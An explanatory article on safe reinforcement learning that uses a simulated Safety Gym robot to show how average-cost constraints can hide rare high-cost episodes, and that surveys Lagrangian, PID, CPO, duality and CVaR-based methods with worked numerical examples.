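# Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Their Evaluation: Average Performance and the Coverage of Rare, Risky Events

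## What safe reinforcement learning is and what it means to miss a risky event

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some measure of harm within a limit. Its intended applications include robots, self-driving cars, medical treatment and power grids, where an agent that usually does well but occasionally does something terrible is of little use. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where it matters to perform reasonably, to respect safety constraints, or both. Researchers commonly check the constraint by running the trained agent a modest number of times and averaging the harm. For several different reasons,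 this average can be within the limit even when the agent is dangerous.

The example throughout is a small robot that moves about a flat floor in a simulator. It has two driven wheels and a third that rolls freely. One circle on the floor is the goal, and when the robot reaches it, the simulator puts a new goal somewhere else. Other circles are hazards, which the robot can drive through but should avoid. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced this robot and its floor as part of Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for testing safe reinforcement learning.

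### Reward, cost and budget

At every time step, the robot reads its sensors and sets its motors. Its policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns the readings into motor commands. A policy may always give the same command in the same state, or it may assign probabilities to several commands and draw one. An episode is one run from a starting position until the task ends or time runs out. Much benchmark work uses a time limit of 1,000 steps.

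The simulator returns two numbers at each step. The reward goes up when the robot moves towards the goal. The cost is 1 if the robot is inside a hazard and 0 if it is not. Adding up the rewards over an episode gives the return, and adding up the costs gives the episode cost, so a robot that spends 40 of its 1,000 steps in hazards has an episode cost of 40. (Many textbooks weight later steps less, by a discount factor, and training algorithms often do the same. Tests generally use the plain sums.)

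The simulator also rearranges the floor before each episode. It draws the starting position, the layout and the physics of the robot's movement from a probability distribution called the training distribution.

The standard formal statement of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. The task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

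$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return, $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected episode cost, and $d$ is the budget, a number that the designer chooses. In much benchmark work $d$ is 25. "Expected" means averaged over everything that chance decides: the layout, the starting position, the robot's own random choices and any randomness in how it moves.

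*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common formulations, including the limit on expected cost. A designer could instead cap the probability that the robot ever enters a hazard, or require every step to respect a limit with probability 1. Wachi and colleagues say the expected-cost formulation is popular because it is convenient. Expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected return, so the same methods can handle both.

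Ray and colleagues give three reasons to keep a separate cost rather than subtract a penalty from the reward for every step in a hazard and train an ordinary agent on the difference. First, no formula converts the safety level the designer wants into the right size of penalty, so the designer cannot check the choice before training. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns to go through hazards, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty ignores any requirement to stay safe during training. Third, safety requirements usually have a level beyond which reducing the cost further brings no useful gain, and a budget specifies that level while a penalty does not.

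A toy example shows the trouble with penalties. Suppose the robot always starts at a fork. The long way round earns a return of 10 at no cost. The short way, through the hazards, earns 20 and costs 100. With a budget of 25, the best policy takes the short way in one episode out of four, for an expected return of 12.5 and an expected cost of 25. If a penalty of $p$ per unit of cost replaces the budget, the short way is worth $20 - 100p$, so the robot always takes it when $p$ is below 0.1 and never takes it when $p$ is above 0.1. At exactly 0.1 the two routes tie, so taking the short way one time in two scores the same as taking it one time in four.

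This is a known feature of constrained problems. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit Eitan Altman's 1999 work with the result that the best policy in a CMDP may have to randomise. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, prove that a fixed reward on states and actions cannot express a wider class of problems that includes CMDPs. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, offer practical support from outside reinforcement learning, using the example of a neural network that had to have at least half of its parameters removed. Finding a penalty that achieved this took seven full training runs, while a method that worked on the constraint directly needed one. They also concede that a constraint satisfied on the training data need not hold on new data.

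The robot can break its constraint while it is learning or after it has stopped learning and been put to use. Learning requires trying things, and some of them will be bad. Those mistakes do no harm in a simulator, but on a factory floor they are real collisions. How the finished policy behaves is a separate question, because a robot could learn without a single accident and still end up with a mediocre policy, or crash ten thousand times in simulation and end up with a careful one.

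Ray and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the final policy's return, its cost, and the average cost per step over all of training. They acknowledge that a training run whose cost swings wildly can have the same average as a run with a steady cost, and that a very long run can dilute very high costs early in training. Most of the evidence on rare events concerns finished policies, where averages have the same weakness.

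### What an average leaves open

The CMDP constraint limits only the mean episode cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that has zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, yet one episode in ten costs four times the budget. A policy that makes a robot clip the edge of a hazard for 10 steps in every episode also has a mean cost of 10, so the two policies are equally safe under the constraint.

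Because costs cannot be negative, the mean limits how often high-cost episodes can occur. If the mean is 25, at most a quarter of episodes can cost 100 or more, and at most one in 40 can cost 1,000, which is the maximum when a step adds no more than 1. This limit still allows serious failures. A robot that spends one in 40 episodes entirely in a hazard, and incurs no cost in the rest, meets the budget exactly.

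A lopsided distribution can arise even when training succeeds. In the example of the robot at the fork, the best policy under the constraint has a cost of 100 in a quarter of all episodes, and a better optimiser would find that policy more reliably.

To describe the bad end of the distribution, researchers often use conditional value at risk, or CVaR. CVaR at level 0.1 is the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. With 100 test episodes the calculation is easy: sort them by cost, take the ten most costly, and average those. For the policy with 90 clean episodes and 10 bad ones the answer is 100. For the robot that always costs 10, it is 10. The general definition, for a random episode cost $C$, is

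$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du$$

where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost at position $u$ when all episodes stand in order from cheapest to most costly, so that $u = 0.9$ marks the start of the worst tenth. Notation varies between papers. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), $\alpha$ stands for the part that the average leaves out, so the worst tenth of episodes is level 0.9 there and level 0.1 here.

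Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe when its CVaR at level 0.1 is within the budget. This is stricter than requiring the mean cost to be within the budget. A policy with a mean cost of 25 can have a CVaR at level 0.1 anywhere from 25, if all episodes cost the same, to 250, if the worst tenth of episodes account for all the cost. In the experiments in *BCPPO* (2026), which proposes a training method aimed at tail risk, 18 of the 175 final policies met the budget on mean cost but exceeded it on measured CVaR. Most combinations of method and task did not show this pattern.

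CVaR is still an average, but over only the worst episodes, so it can also hide a rare, high-cost episode. If 99 episodes have no cost and one has a cost of 200, the mean is 2 and the CVaR at level 0.1 is 20. With a budget of 25, the policy is tail-safe even though one episode cost eight times the budget.

### Four ways to miss a risk

Even if the robot passes its test with a mean cost of 10 over 100 episodes, it could still be dangerous in four ways. These are easy to confuse because in each case the robot scores well and then has a serious accident, but each needs different evidence and a different remedy.

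The test may have recorded dangerous episodes that the mean cost hides. Suppose a ring of hazards surrounded the goal in ten of the 100 layouts, and the robot drove through it every time. Those ten episodes are already in the test records, so exposing the danger requires no further testing, only reporting the spread of costs or the CVaR alongside the mean. Repairing the policy is harder, because it has to be retrained under a constraint that responds to bad episodes, which may reduce its return.

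Another possibility is that the test was too short. Suppose that in one out of 1,000 layouts the simulator produces, the robot starts in a pocket between hazards, gets stuck, and incurs a cost of 1,000. The chance that 100 independent episodes contain no such layout is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. In that case, switching from the mean to the CVaR does not help, because both are computed from the same 100 episodes. Even knowing the true values of both would not be enough to reveal the problem here. If all other episodes have zero cost, the true mean is 1 and the true CVaR at level 0.1 is 10. The tester needs either many more episodes or a way to steer the test towards layouts where failure is likely, and also needs a separate limit on how often a failure of this size may happen.

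However, running more episodes cannot show how a robot handles a situation that the simulator never generates. In the Safety Gym tasks where a robot has to reach a goal, the hazards stay in place for the whole episode. Moving obstacles appear only in the button-pressing tasks, so a robot trained and tested on the goal task has never met anything that moves towards it. Ray and colleagues randomise the layouts so that a robot cannot memorise them, but they do not divide the layouts into training and test sets. The test therefore shows how the robot copes with new layouts from the same distribution it trained on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes the corresponding problem of making a cleaning robot recognise, and behave sensibly in, an environment unlike the one it trained in. Evidence on this has to come from outside the training distribution, either from tests that deliberately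 change the conditions or from records of systems in use. One remedy is to train on a wider range of situations, but someone has to think of those situations first.

In practice, running too few test episodes can be hard to distinguish from leaving a situation out of the test distribution. A layout with a probability of one in a billion is technically part of the distribution, but an ordinary test will almost certainly not include it.

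The fourth way to miss a risk is to leave it out of the cost function, so that it happens during testing but isn't counted. Safety Gym's goal task has two versions with hazards, and both also put vases on the floor, but hitting a vase adds to the cost only in the harder version. A robot on the easier version could therefore hit the vase in every one of its 100 test episodes and still have a mean cost, CVaR and worst-episode cost of zero. The benchmark's designers chose this deliberately, and it does no harm in a simulator, but real cost functions have unintended gaps. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an earlier set of simple test environments, describes a similar case in which a robot's objective is only to move a box, which gives it no reason to avoid a vase in its path.

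If the cost function doesn't count broken vases, no amount of sampling or statistical analysis of the recorded cost will reveal one. Someone has to look at what the robot did, or hear from the people whose vases it broke, and then change the cost function. Ray and colleagues discuss a similar criticism, that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want out of the reward function and into the cost function. They reply that agents can learn cost functions from human data, just as they can learn reward functions, and they conjecture that a rule such as not striking a person would transfer between tasks more easily than a reward would. That seems plausible for striking people, but a learned cost function would cover vases only if the human data included judgements about them.

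## Algorithms that limit average cost, and what has been proved about them

Most algorithms for the CMDP take one of two approaches. Lagrangian methods subtract a weighted cost from the reward and adjust the weight until the average cost settles at the limit. Trust-region methods, beginning with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), change the policy in small steps and check each step against the limit. Both approaches control only the expected cost per episode.

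### Lagrangian methods

A Lagrangian method replaces the constrained problem with a single quantity:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost, measured in units of return. Training repeats three steps. The learner runs the current policy $\pi_k$ for a batch of episodes and averages the return and the cost. It then changes the policy a little to raise $J_R - \lambda J_C$, treating $\lambda$ as fixed. Finally it updates the multiplier:

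$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + K_I\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\bigr)$$

$\lambda$ increases if the average cost was above the budget and decreases if it was below, but never falls below zero. The constant $K_I$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes.

Suppose the robot is at a fork again, but now the fast route has a return of 10 and a cost of 50, the slow route has a return of 4 and no cost, and the expected cost must not exceed 25. If the robot takes the fast route with probability $p$, its expected return is $4 + 6p$ and its expected cost is $50p$. The limit allows $p$ up to one half, so the best policy takes each route with equal probability, for an expected return of 7 and an expected cost of 25. The matching Lagrange multiplier is 0.12, because subtracting 0.12 times the cost from the return gives the fast route a value of $10 - 50 \times 0.12 = 4$, the same as the slow route.

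This policy satisfies the constraint exactly, yet half of its episodes have a cost of 50, twice the budget. Its CVaR at level 0.1 is also 50. Keeping every episode within 25 would require the robot to take the slow route every time, for a return of 4. A Lagrangian method that works perfectly will move away from that policy, because that policy's average cost is 25 below the budget.

### Why the cost oscillates, and the PID correction

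The multiplier depends on the sum of past violations, so it responds late. Suppose each update moves $p$ by 0.009 times the slope of $L$, and $K_I$ is 0.001. The robot starts at the right policy, $p = 0.5$, but with $\lambda = 0$, which is a common starting value. With no penalty on cost at first, $p$ rises and the average cost exceeds the budget of 25. The cost peaks at 43 when the multiplier reaches its correct value of 0.12. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above 25, and reaches 0.24, twice the correct value, when the cost returns to 25. The cost then falls to 7 before $\lambda$ is back down to 0.12. If we treat the updates as continuous, the cycle takes about 42 updates and repeats forever.

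In this example, return and cost are both linear in $p$, so it lacks the curvature that usually damps the cycle in real training problems. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, still found oscillation, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as in the example. Control engineers see the same pattern in badly tuned integral controllers, which respond only to accumulated error.

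Their remedy comes from the same field. A PID controller also responds to the present error (the proportional term) and to its rate of change (the derivative term):

$$\lambda_k = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P \Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D \partial_k\bigr)$$

Here $\Delta_k = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ is the current violation, $I_k = \max(0, I_{k-1} + \Delta_k)$ is the running total, and $\partial_k = \max(0, J_C(\pi_k) - J_C(\pi_{k-1}))$ is the latest increase in cost. The derivative term is zero when the cost falls, so it counteracts increases without slowing decreases. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method. In the two-route example, a $K_P$ of about 0.013 is enough to stop the cycling, and the cost rises once to about 32 before settling at 25.

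Stooke and colleagues found that the proportional term damped the oscillations in their experiments while keeping returns high. Raising $K_I$ alone also removed the oscillations, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and returns fell. Multiplying all rewards by ten does not change the best policy, but it makes the correct $\lambda$ ten times larger, so the old settings respond too weakly. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescaled the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient, which made training nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

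*Saute RL* (2022), however, reports no significant difference between the PID version and an ordinary Lagrangian method on its own set of tasks, even after considerable tuning. Researchers are also still working on the lag. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) add a correction that acts only while the policy is over budget. It increases the effective multiplier in proportion to the violation, and by more when the cost responds only weakly to changes in the policy. They report faster recovery from violations than with earlier Lagrangian and penalty methods.

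All these corrections improve the course of training. In the two-route example, the PID controller converges to the coin toss, while the ordinary method keeps oscillating around it.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

A Lagrangian learner may exceed the budget for many updates before its multiplier rises enough to correct it, which matters if the robot is learning in the real world. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) aims to keep every policy during training close to the budget.

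The difficulty is that nobody knows a new policy's cost before running it. CPO estimates it from data that the old policy has already collected, using the cost advantage $A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)$. This is the extra future cost to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then returning to the old policy $\pi_k$, compared with following $\pi_k$ throughout. Averaging the advantage over the new policy's actions, in the states that the old policy visited, gives

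$$J_C(\pi) \approx J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\; a \sim \pi}\bigl[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\bigr]$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $J_C$ is now the discounted cost. The estimate goes wrong to the extent that the new policy visits different states. CPO therefore only considers policies inside a trust region, meaning those whose average distance from the old policy is at most $\delta$. It measures the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

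Even this local problem is too expensive to solve exactly for a neural network with thousands of parameters. CPO simplifies it by treating return and cost as linear in the change of parameters $x$:

$$\max_x \; g^{\top}x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^{\top}x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}x^{\top}Hx \le \delta$$

The vectors $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of return and cost, $c = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ is the current excess over the budget, and the matrix $H$ approximates the KL divergence. The trust region is an ellipsoid, and the cost constraint is a plane that cuts through it. CPO picks the point in the ellipsoid with the highest return on the permitted side of the plane. With one constraint, a formula gives this point. The calculation also produces a multiplier, but CPO recomputes it at each update, so it does not accumulate past violations.

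Because the linear picture is only approximate, CPO then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraint. Sometimes the policy is so far over budget that no point of the ellipsoid is on the permitted side. In that case CPO takes a recovery step:

$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b$$

This goes to the edge of the trust region in the direction that lowers the cost fastest, whatever it does to the reward.

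Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian method on simulated robots, using the same trust-region updates for both. CPO brought the average cost almost directly to the limit and kept it there, while the Lagrangian method often over- or under-corrected. In one task, a four-legged robot trained with the Lagrangian method stayed roughly within its cost limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th update. Its cost then rose too quickly for the multiplier to keep up. However, Stooke and colleagues note that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better in Ray and colleagues' comparison on Safety Gym.

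### How far one CPO update can exceed the budget

Achiam and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage from a single update. If $\pi_{k+1}$ solves the local problem exactly, then

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest size, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. The limit does not grow from one update to the next, because each update starts from a fresh value of $J_C(\pi_k)$.

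The experiments used $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.01$, which makes the permitted excess about 5,600 times $\epsilon_C$. If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted cost of an episode is at most $1/(1-\gamma) = 200$. With a budget of 10, the value used for the four-legged robot in the task above, the bound is therefore below 200 only if $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.034. Near a hazard, where one action can lead to several extra steps inside it, a change of policy could easily shift the expected cost by more than that. If $\epsilon_C$ were 0.1, guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 would require a $\delta$ of about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, roughly 300,000 times smaller than the value used.

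So the bound gives a reason to take small steps, but it does not guarantee that the policies CPO actually produces satisfy the constraint. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They derive a stricter update that would satisfy the constraint at every step, but do not use it because its steps would be too small in practice. They also recommend a safety margin, which they create by adding to the cost a learned prediction of whether the robot will soon enter an unsafe state. In their experiments, this almost entirely made up for CPO's approximation errors.

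Newer work uses the same framework. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from CPO's local problem, and *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) develops a trust-region method for tasks that run indefinitely, with its own worst-case bound on constraint violation.

### FOCOPS, projections and penalties

Several other algorithms divide CPO's update into two stages. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) first takes a step that improves reward, then moves the result to the nearest policy that satisfies the approximate constraint. According to *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025), FOCOPS (First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space) first finds a good feasible policy, which the neural network may not be able to represent, and then fits the network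 to that policy. It is a first-order method, so it uses only gradients and avoids CPO's computationally intensive matrix calculations. Hazra and colleagues object that projection methods often cannot guarantee the best policy.

Their own method belongs to a third group, which penalises only the amount by which the average cost exceeds the budget, rather than every unit of cost at a fixed rate. In the two-route example, a penalty of $\eta \max(0, 50p - 25)$ is zero up to $p = 0.5$ and makes any higher $p$ unattractive if $\eta$ is above 0.12. The designer therefore needs only a large enough $\eta$, not an exact value. Hazra and colleagues prove a similar result for a smoothed penalty that also gives a small bonus for staying well inside the budget. But these penalties still depend only on the average cost, so these methods, like the others, would accept the coin toss.

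### Why a price can stand in for a budget

Lagrangian methods rest on a theorem about the gap between two numbers. One is the best return that any policy can achieve within the budget. The other comes from the dual function,

$$D(\lambda) = \max_{\pi}\; \bigl[J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr]$$

which is the best score available when cost has price $\lambda$ and the robot gets a credit for its budget. A policy within the budget scores at least its own return, so $D(\lambda)$ is never less than the best return within the budget. The lowest value of $D$ over all prices is the tightest such ceiling, and the distance from it to the best constrained return is the duality gap.

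In the two-route example, $D(\lambda) = \max(10 - 50\lambda,\, 4) + 25\lambda$. This is 10 at $\lambda = 0$, falls to its minimum of 7 at $\lambda = 0.12$ and rises to 9 at $\lambda = 0.2$. The minimum equals the return of the coin-tossing policy, so the gap is zero. If the robot is not allowed to randomise, the best it can do within the budget is the slow route, for a return of 4, while the minimum of $D$ is still 7. The gap is then 3, and no value of $\lambda$ reliably leads to the right answer.

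Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the duality gap is zero for CMDPs in general. They assume discounted sums, bounded rewards and costs, and a policy class that includes every way of assigning probabilities to actions. They also assume Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to satisfy the constraint by some margin. The result is not obvious, because return is not a concave function of the policy and the usual theory of convex optimisation does not apply directly.

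The proof uses each policy's occupation measure, which records the discounted share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair. Return and cost are both linear functions of this measure. The set of possible measures is convex, so any weighted average of two policies' measures is the measure of some third policy, whose return and cost are the same weighted average of theirs. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the budget, which makes the tightest upper bound equal to the true optimum.

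The result extends to neural networks, up to a small error. If a network can imitate any policy to within $\epsilon$ in every state, the imitation's occupation measure is within $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the original policy's. At $\gamma = 0.995$ this bound is $200\epsilon$. Two occupation measures cannot differ by more than 2, so the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below 0.01.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from the theorem that constrained learning is no harder than ordinary learning, apart from the fairly simple task of finding the multipliers. The two-route example suggests some caution, because the tie that arose with fixed penalties remains. With the correct multiplier of 0.12, always taking the fast route scores as well as the coin toss, so the learner still has to find the right mixture. Paternain and colleagues add that the theorem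 is not itself a procedure, because evaluating $D$ requires a maximisation that is intractable for general policies.

### How much violation learning involves

Another group of theorems concerns the learning process. They limit two totals over $K$ episodes. Regret is the return lost compared with the best policy within the budget. Violation comes in two versions, which Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, set side by side. Written in terms of cost, they are

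$$\text{soft} = \max\Bigl(0, \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(J_C(\pi_k) - d\bigr)\Bigr), \qquad \text{hard} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\bigl(0,\; J_C(\pi_k) - d\bigr)$$

Soft violation lets cautious episodes offset reckless ones. If a learner alternates between always fast and always slow, its soft violation never exceeds 25, but its hard violation grows by 25 every two episodes. The name "hard" is slightly misleading because $J_C(\pi_k)$ is still an expectation. A learner that tosses the fair coin in every episode has zero violation in both senses, even though half of its episodes incur a cost of twice the budget.

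The table lists the best-known kinds of result. The bounds use soft violation and omit constants and logarithmic factors. The last row covers tasks that run for $T$ steps without a break.

| Type of problem | What the learner has in advance | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite list of states | The list of states | $\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$, or zero for some algorithms |
| Transitions linear in known features | The features | $\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$, or zero for some algorithms |
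| Transitions linear in unknown features | A finite set of candidate models that includes the true one | $\sqrt{K}$, or $K^{3/4}$ counting exploratory actions | The same as for regret |
| Finite list of states, no episodes | Rewards, costs and the room to spare in Slater's condition | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |

When a total grows like $\sqrt{K}$, the average per episode shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. The factors that the table leaves out can be enormous. One of the bounds for finite problems that Zhou and colleagues list is $\sqrt{|S|^3 |A| H^4 K}$, for $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and $H$ steps per episode. With only 100 states, 5 actions and 100 steps, the bound on the average violation falls below 1 only after about $5 \times 10^{14}$ episodes. A real learner would probably do far better than this worst-case bound, but the theorem does not guarantee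 it.

The last two rows of the table are results from 2026. Zhou and colleagues give what they describe as the first such guarantees for continuous states when the learner has to discover the useful features for itself. Their count of $K$ excludes the steps the learner takes to reach the states it samples, and they state that their guarantees do not imply safety in each episode during learning. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) gives the first computationally efficient algorithm to reach $\sqrt{T}$ for a broad class of continuing tasks with finitely many states. Its violation total also lets a surplus at one time cancel an excess at another.

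Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) complained in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that few studies had looked at how much data safe learning requires. There are more now, but they concern problems much simpler than a robot controlled by a neural network.

### What neural-network training breaks

Boundedness and Slater's condition are rarely a problem, because simulated costs are usually bounded and a robot that can stand still away from the hazards typically stays well below its cost budget. Other assumptions fail as soon as training starts.

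The duality theorem and CPO's bound both use the true expected cost. In practice, the learner has only a sample average and advantages estimated by another neural network. For their simulated humanoid, Achiam and colleagues used 50,000 steps per update and episodes of up to 1,000 steps, or about 50 full-length episodes per update. If one episode in 1,000 ends in disaster, about 95% of such batches contain no disaster, so its cost affects neither the multiplier nor CPO's $c$ in those updates.

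The dual function requires the best policy for each value of the Lagrange multiplier. A neural-network learner instead takes a few gradient steps, which may lead to a policy that is hard to improve by small changes but is not the best one. Belouadah and colleagues' convergence result assumes smooth functions and bounded gradients, and it guarantees only an approximate stationary point of a simplified version of the problem, which may be far from the best policy. Their bound on the number of updates grows like $1/\varepsilon^6$, so halving the permitted error $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound by 64.

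Stooke and colleagues point out that earlier convergence proofs depend on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, so the policy can exceed the cost limit for many updates before the penalty takes full effect. Their PID method speeds up the multiplier to avoid this, but they leave a rigorous analysis of the new terms to later work.

Bounds for finite lists of states are useful only for small problems. The simulated four-legged robot in Achiam and colleagues' experiments is far too large for them, because its state is made up of 32 numbers, and rounding each to just two levels gives more than four billion states. Theorems for more general policies exist for continuing tasks, but Yu and colleagues note that these include approximation errors that can grow in proportion to $T$. If the errors grow that fast, the average violation may not shrink however long the robot trains.

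Discounting causes a further mismatch between the cost in the theorem and the cost that matters. With $\gamma = 0.995$, a robot that stays clear of hazards for 500 steps and spends the next 500 inside one has a discounted cost of about 15, which is within a budget of 25, but an undiscounted episode cost of 500. Stooke and colleagues avoid this mismatch by using undiscounted episode costs to update the multiplier. For continuing tasks, Yu and colleagues warn that a limit on discounted cost does not necessarily limit the long-run average.

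Even without these difficulties, and with perfect estimates and unlimited computing power, the theorems would cover only one cost function and one distribution of starting positions, layouts and dynamics. $J_C$ has a different value on a different floor. Requiring a constraint to hold across a range of conditions also changes the mathematics. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the transition probabilities may lie anywhere in an interval and the policy has to handle the worst case. The duality gap is then no longer zero, and it closes only when the interval shrinks to a single value.

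## Algorithms that limit the worst episodes or every single step

A limit on expected cost does not rule out the robot that tosses a coin between a free slow route and a fast route with a cost of 50. To rule it out, a designer can limit the average cost of the worst episodes, limit the share of episodes that go over budget, or forbid violations in every episode or at every step. Each of these constraints lowers the return the robot can earn, compared with a limit on average cost.

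### A form of CVaR that an algorithm can optimise

Some papers define CVaR at level $\alpha$ as the expected cost of the episodes at or above a threshold:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[C \mid C \ge F_C^{-1}(1-\alpha)\bigr]$$

This agrees with the integral definition when costs vary smoothly, but it can be very inaccurate when many episodes have the same cost. If 90 out of 100 episodes cost nothing, the other 10 cost 100 each, and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the threshold is zero. The formula therefore averages all 100 episodes and gives 10, although the worst 20 episodes average 50.

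Both definitions are awkward for training, because the threshold moves whenever the policy changes. In 2000 the mathematicians Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published an equivalent form that avoids the problem:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \min_{\nu}\Bigl(\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\,C-\nu)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Using it means picking any threshold $\nu$, dividing the average amount by which episodes exceed $\nu$ by $\alpha$, and adding $\nu$. In the example with $\alpha = 0.2$, a threshold of 40 gives $40 + 5 \times 6 = 70$, and a threshold of 0 gives $0 + 5 \times 10 = 50$. The smallest result any threshold gives is 50, which is the right answer.

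For a fixed $\nu$, the expression in brackets is an ordinary expectation, so an algorithm can estimate it by averaging over episodes. If some value of $\nu$ brings the bracket within the budget, the CVaR is within the budget too. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) write the constrained problem this way, with $\nu$ learned alongside the policy, and note that a Lagrangian method can solve it.

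One complication is that only episodes above the threshold contribute to the excess, so at level 0.1 roughly nine tenths of the data don't help improve the policy. Another is that the excess depends on the cost of the whole episode, so the best action now may depend on how much cost the robot has already incurred. Sootla and colleagues describe earlier work in which Yinlam Chow and others gave the policy an extra input to account for this.

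Suppose the robot at the fork takes the fast route with probability $p$, where $p$ is at most 0.1. All its costly episodes then fall in the worst tenth, so the CVaR is $500p$. A budget of 25 allows $p$ to be at most 0.05. At that value, the expected return drops from 7 to 4.3, and one episode in 20 still has a cost of twice the budget.

### Learning the spread of future cost

Many algorithms use a critic, a neural network that predicts what will follow from an action. An ordinary cost critic outputs one number, the expected discounted cost after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A distributional critic describes the whole probability distribution of that future cost, $Z(s,a)$. It learns from the relation

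$$Z(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\, Z(s',a')$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and the equals sign means that the two sides have the same distribution. After each step, the algorithm compares the critic's prediction for the old state with the cost just incurred plus the critic's prediction for the new state, and adjusts the network to reduce the mismatch. Knowledge of a bad outcome therefore works its way back to the states that lead to it.

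The simplest version keeps only a mean $Q_C$ and a variance $V_C$. When the cost of a step depends only on the state and action, the rule for the variance reduces to

$$V_C(s,a) = \gamma^2\bigl(\mathbb{E}[V_C(s',a')] + \mathrm{Var}[Q_C(s',a')]\bigr)$$

The variance of future cost is the average variance that remains after the next step plus the variance due to uncertainty about where that step leads. If a doorway leads to a stretch with a cost of 100 one time in ten and to open floor with no cost otherwise, the future cost at the doorway has a mean of 10, a variance of 900 and a standard deviation of 30, ignoring the discount.

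A more flexible version learns quantiles. To learn the cost that 90% of outcomes stay below, the algorithm penalises underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates. The total penalty is then smallest when 90% of outcomes are below the estimate. One network can learn many quantiles if it takes the quantile level as an input, and averaging its outputs over levels above 0.9 gives the CVaR at level 0.1.

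### Worst-case soft actor-critic

*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) combines a distributional cost critic with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that stores and reuses past experience. The paper begins with a two-step task in which each move earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has a mean cost of 1.8, but its cost exceeds 1.95 in 81% of episodes.

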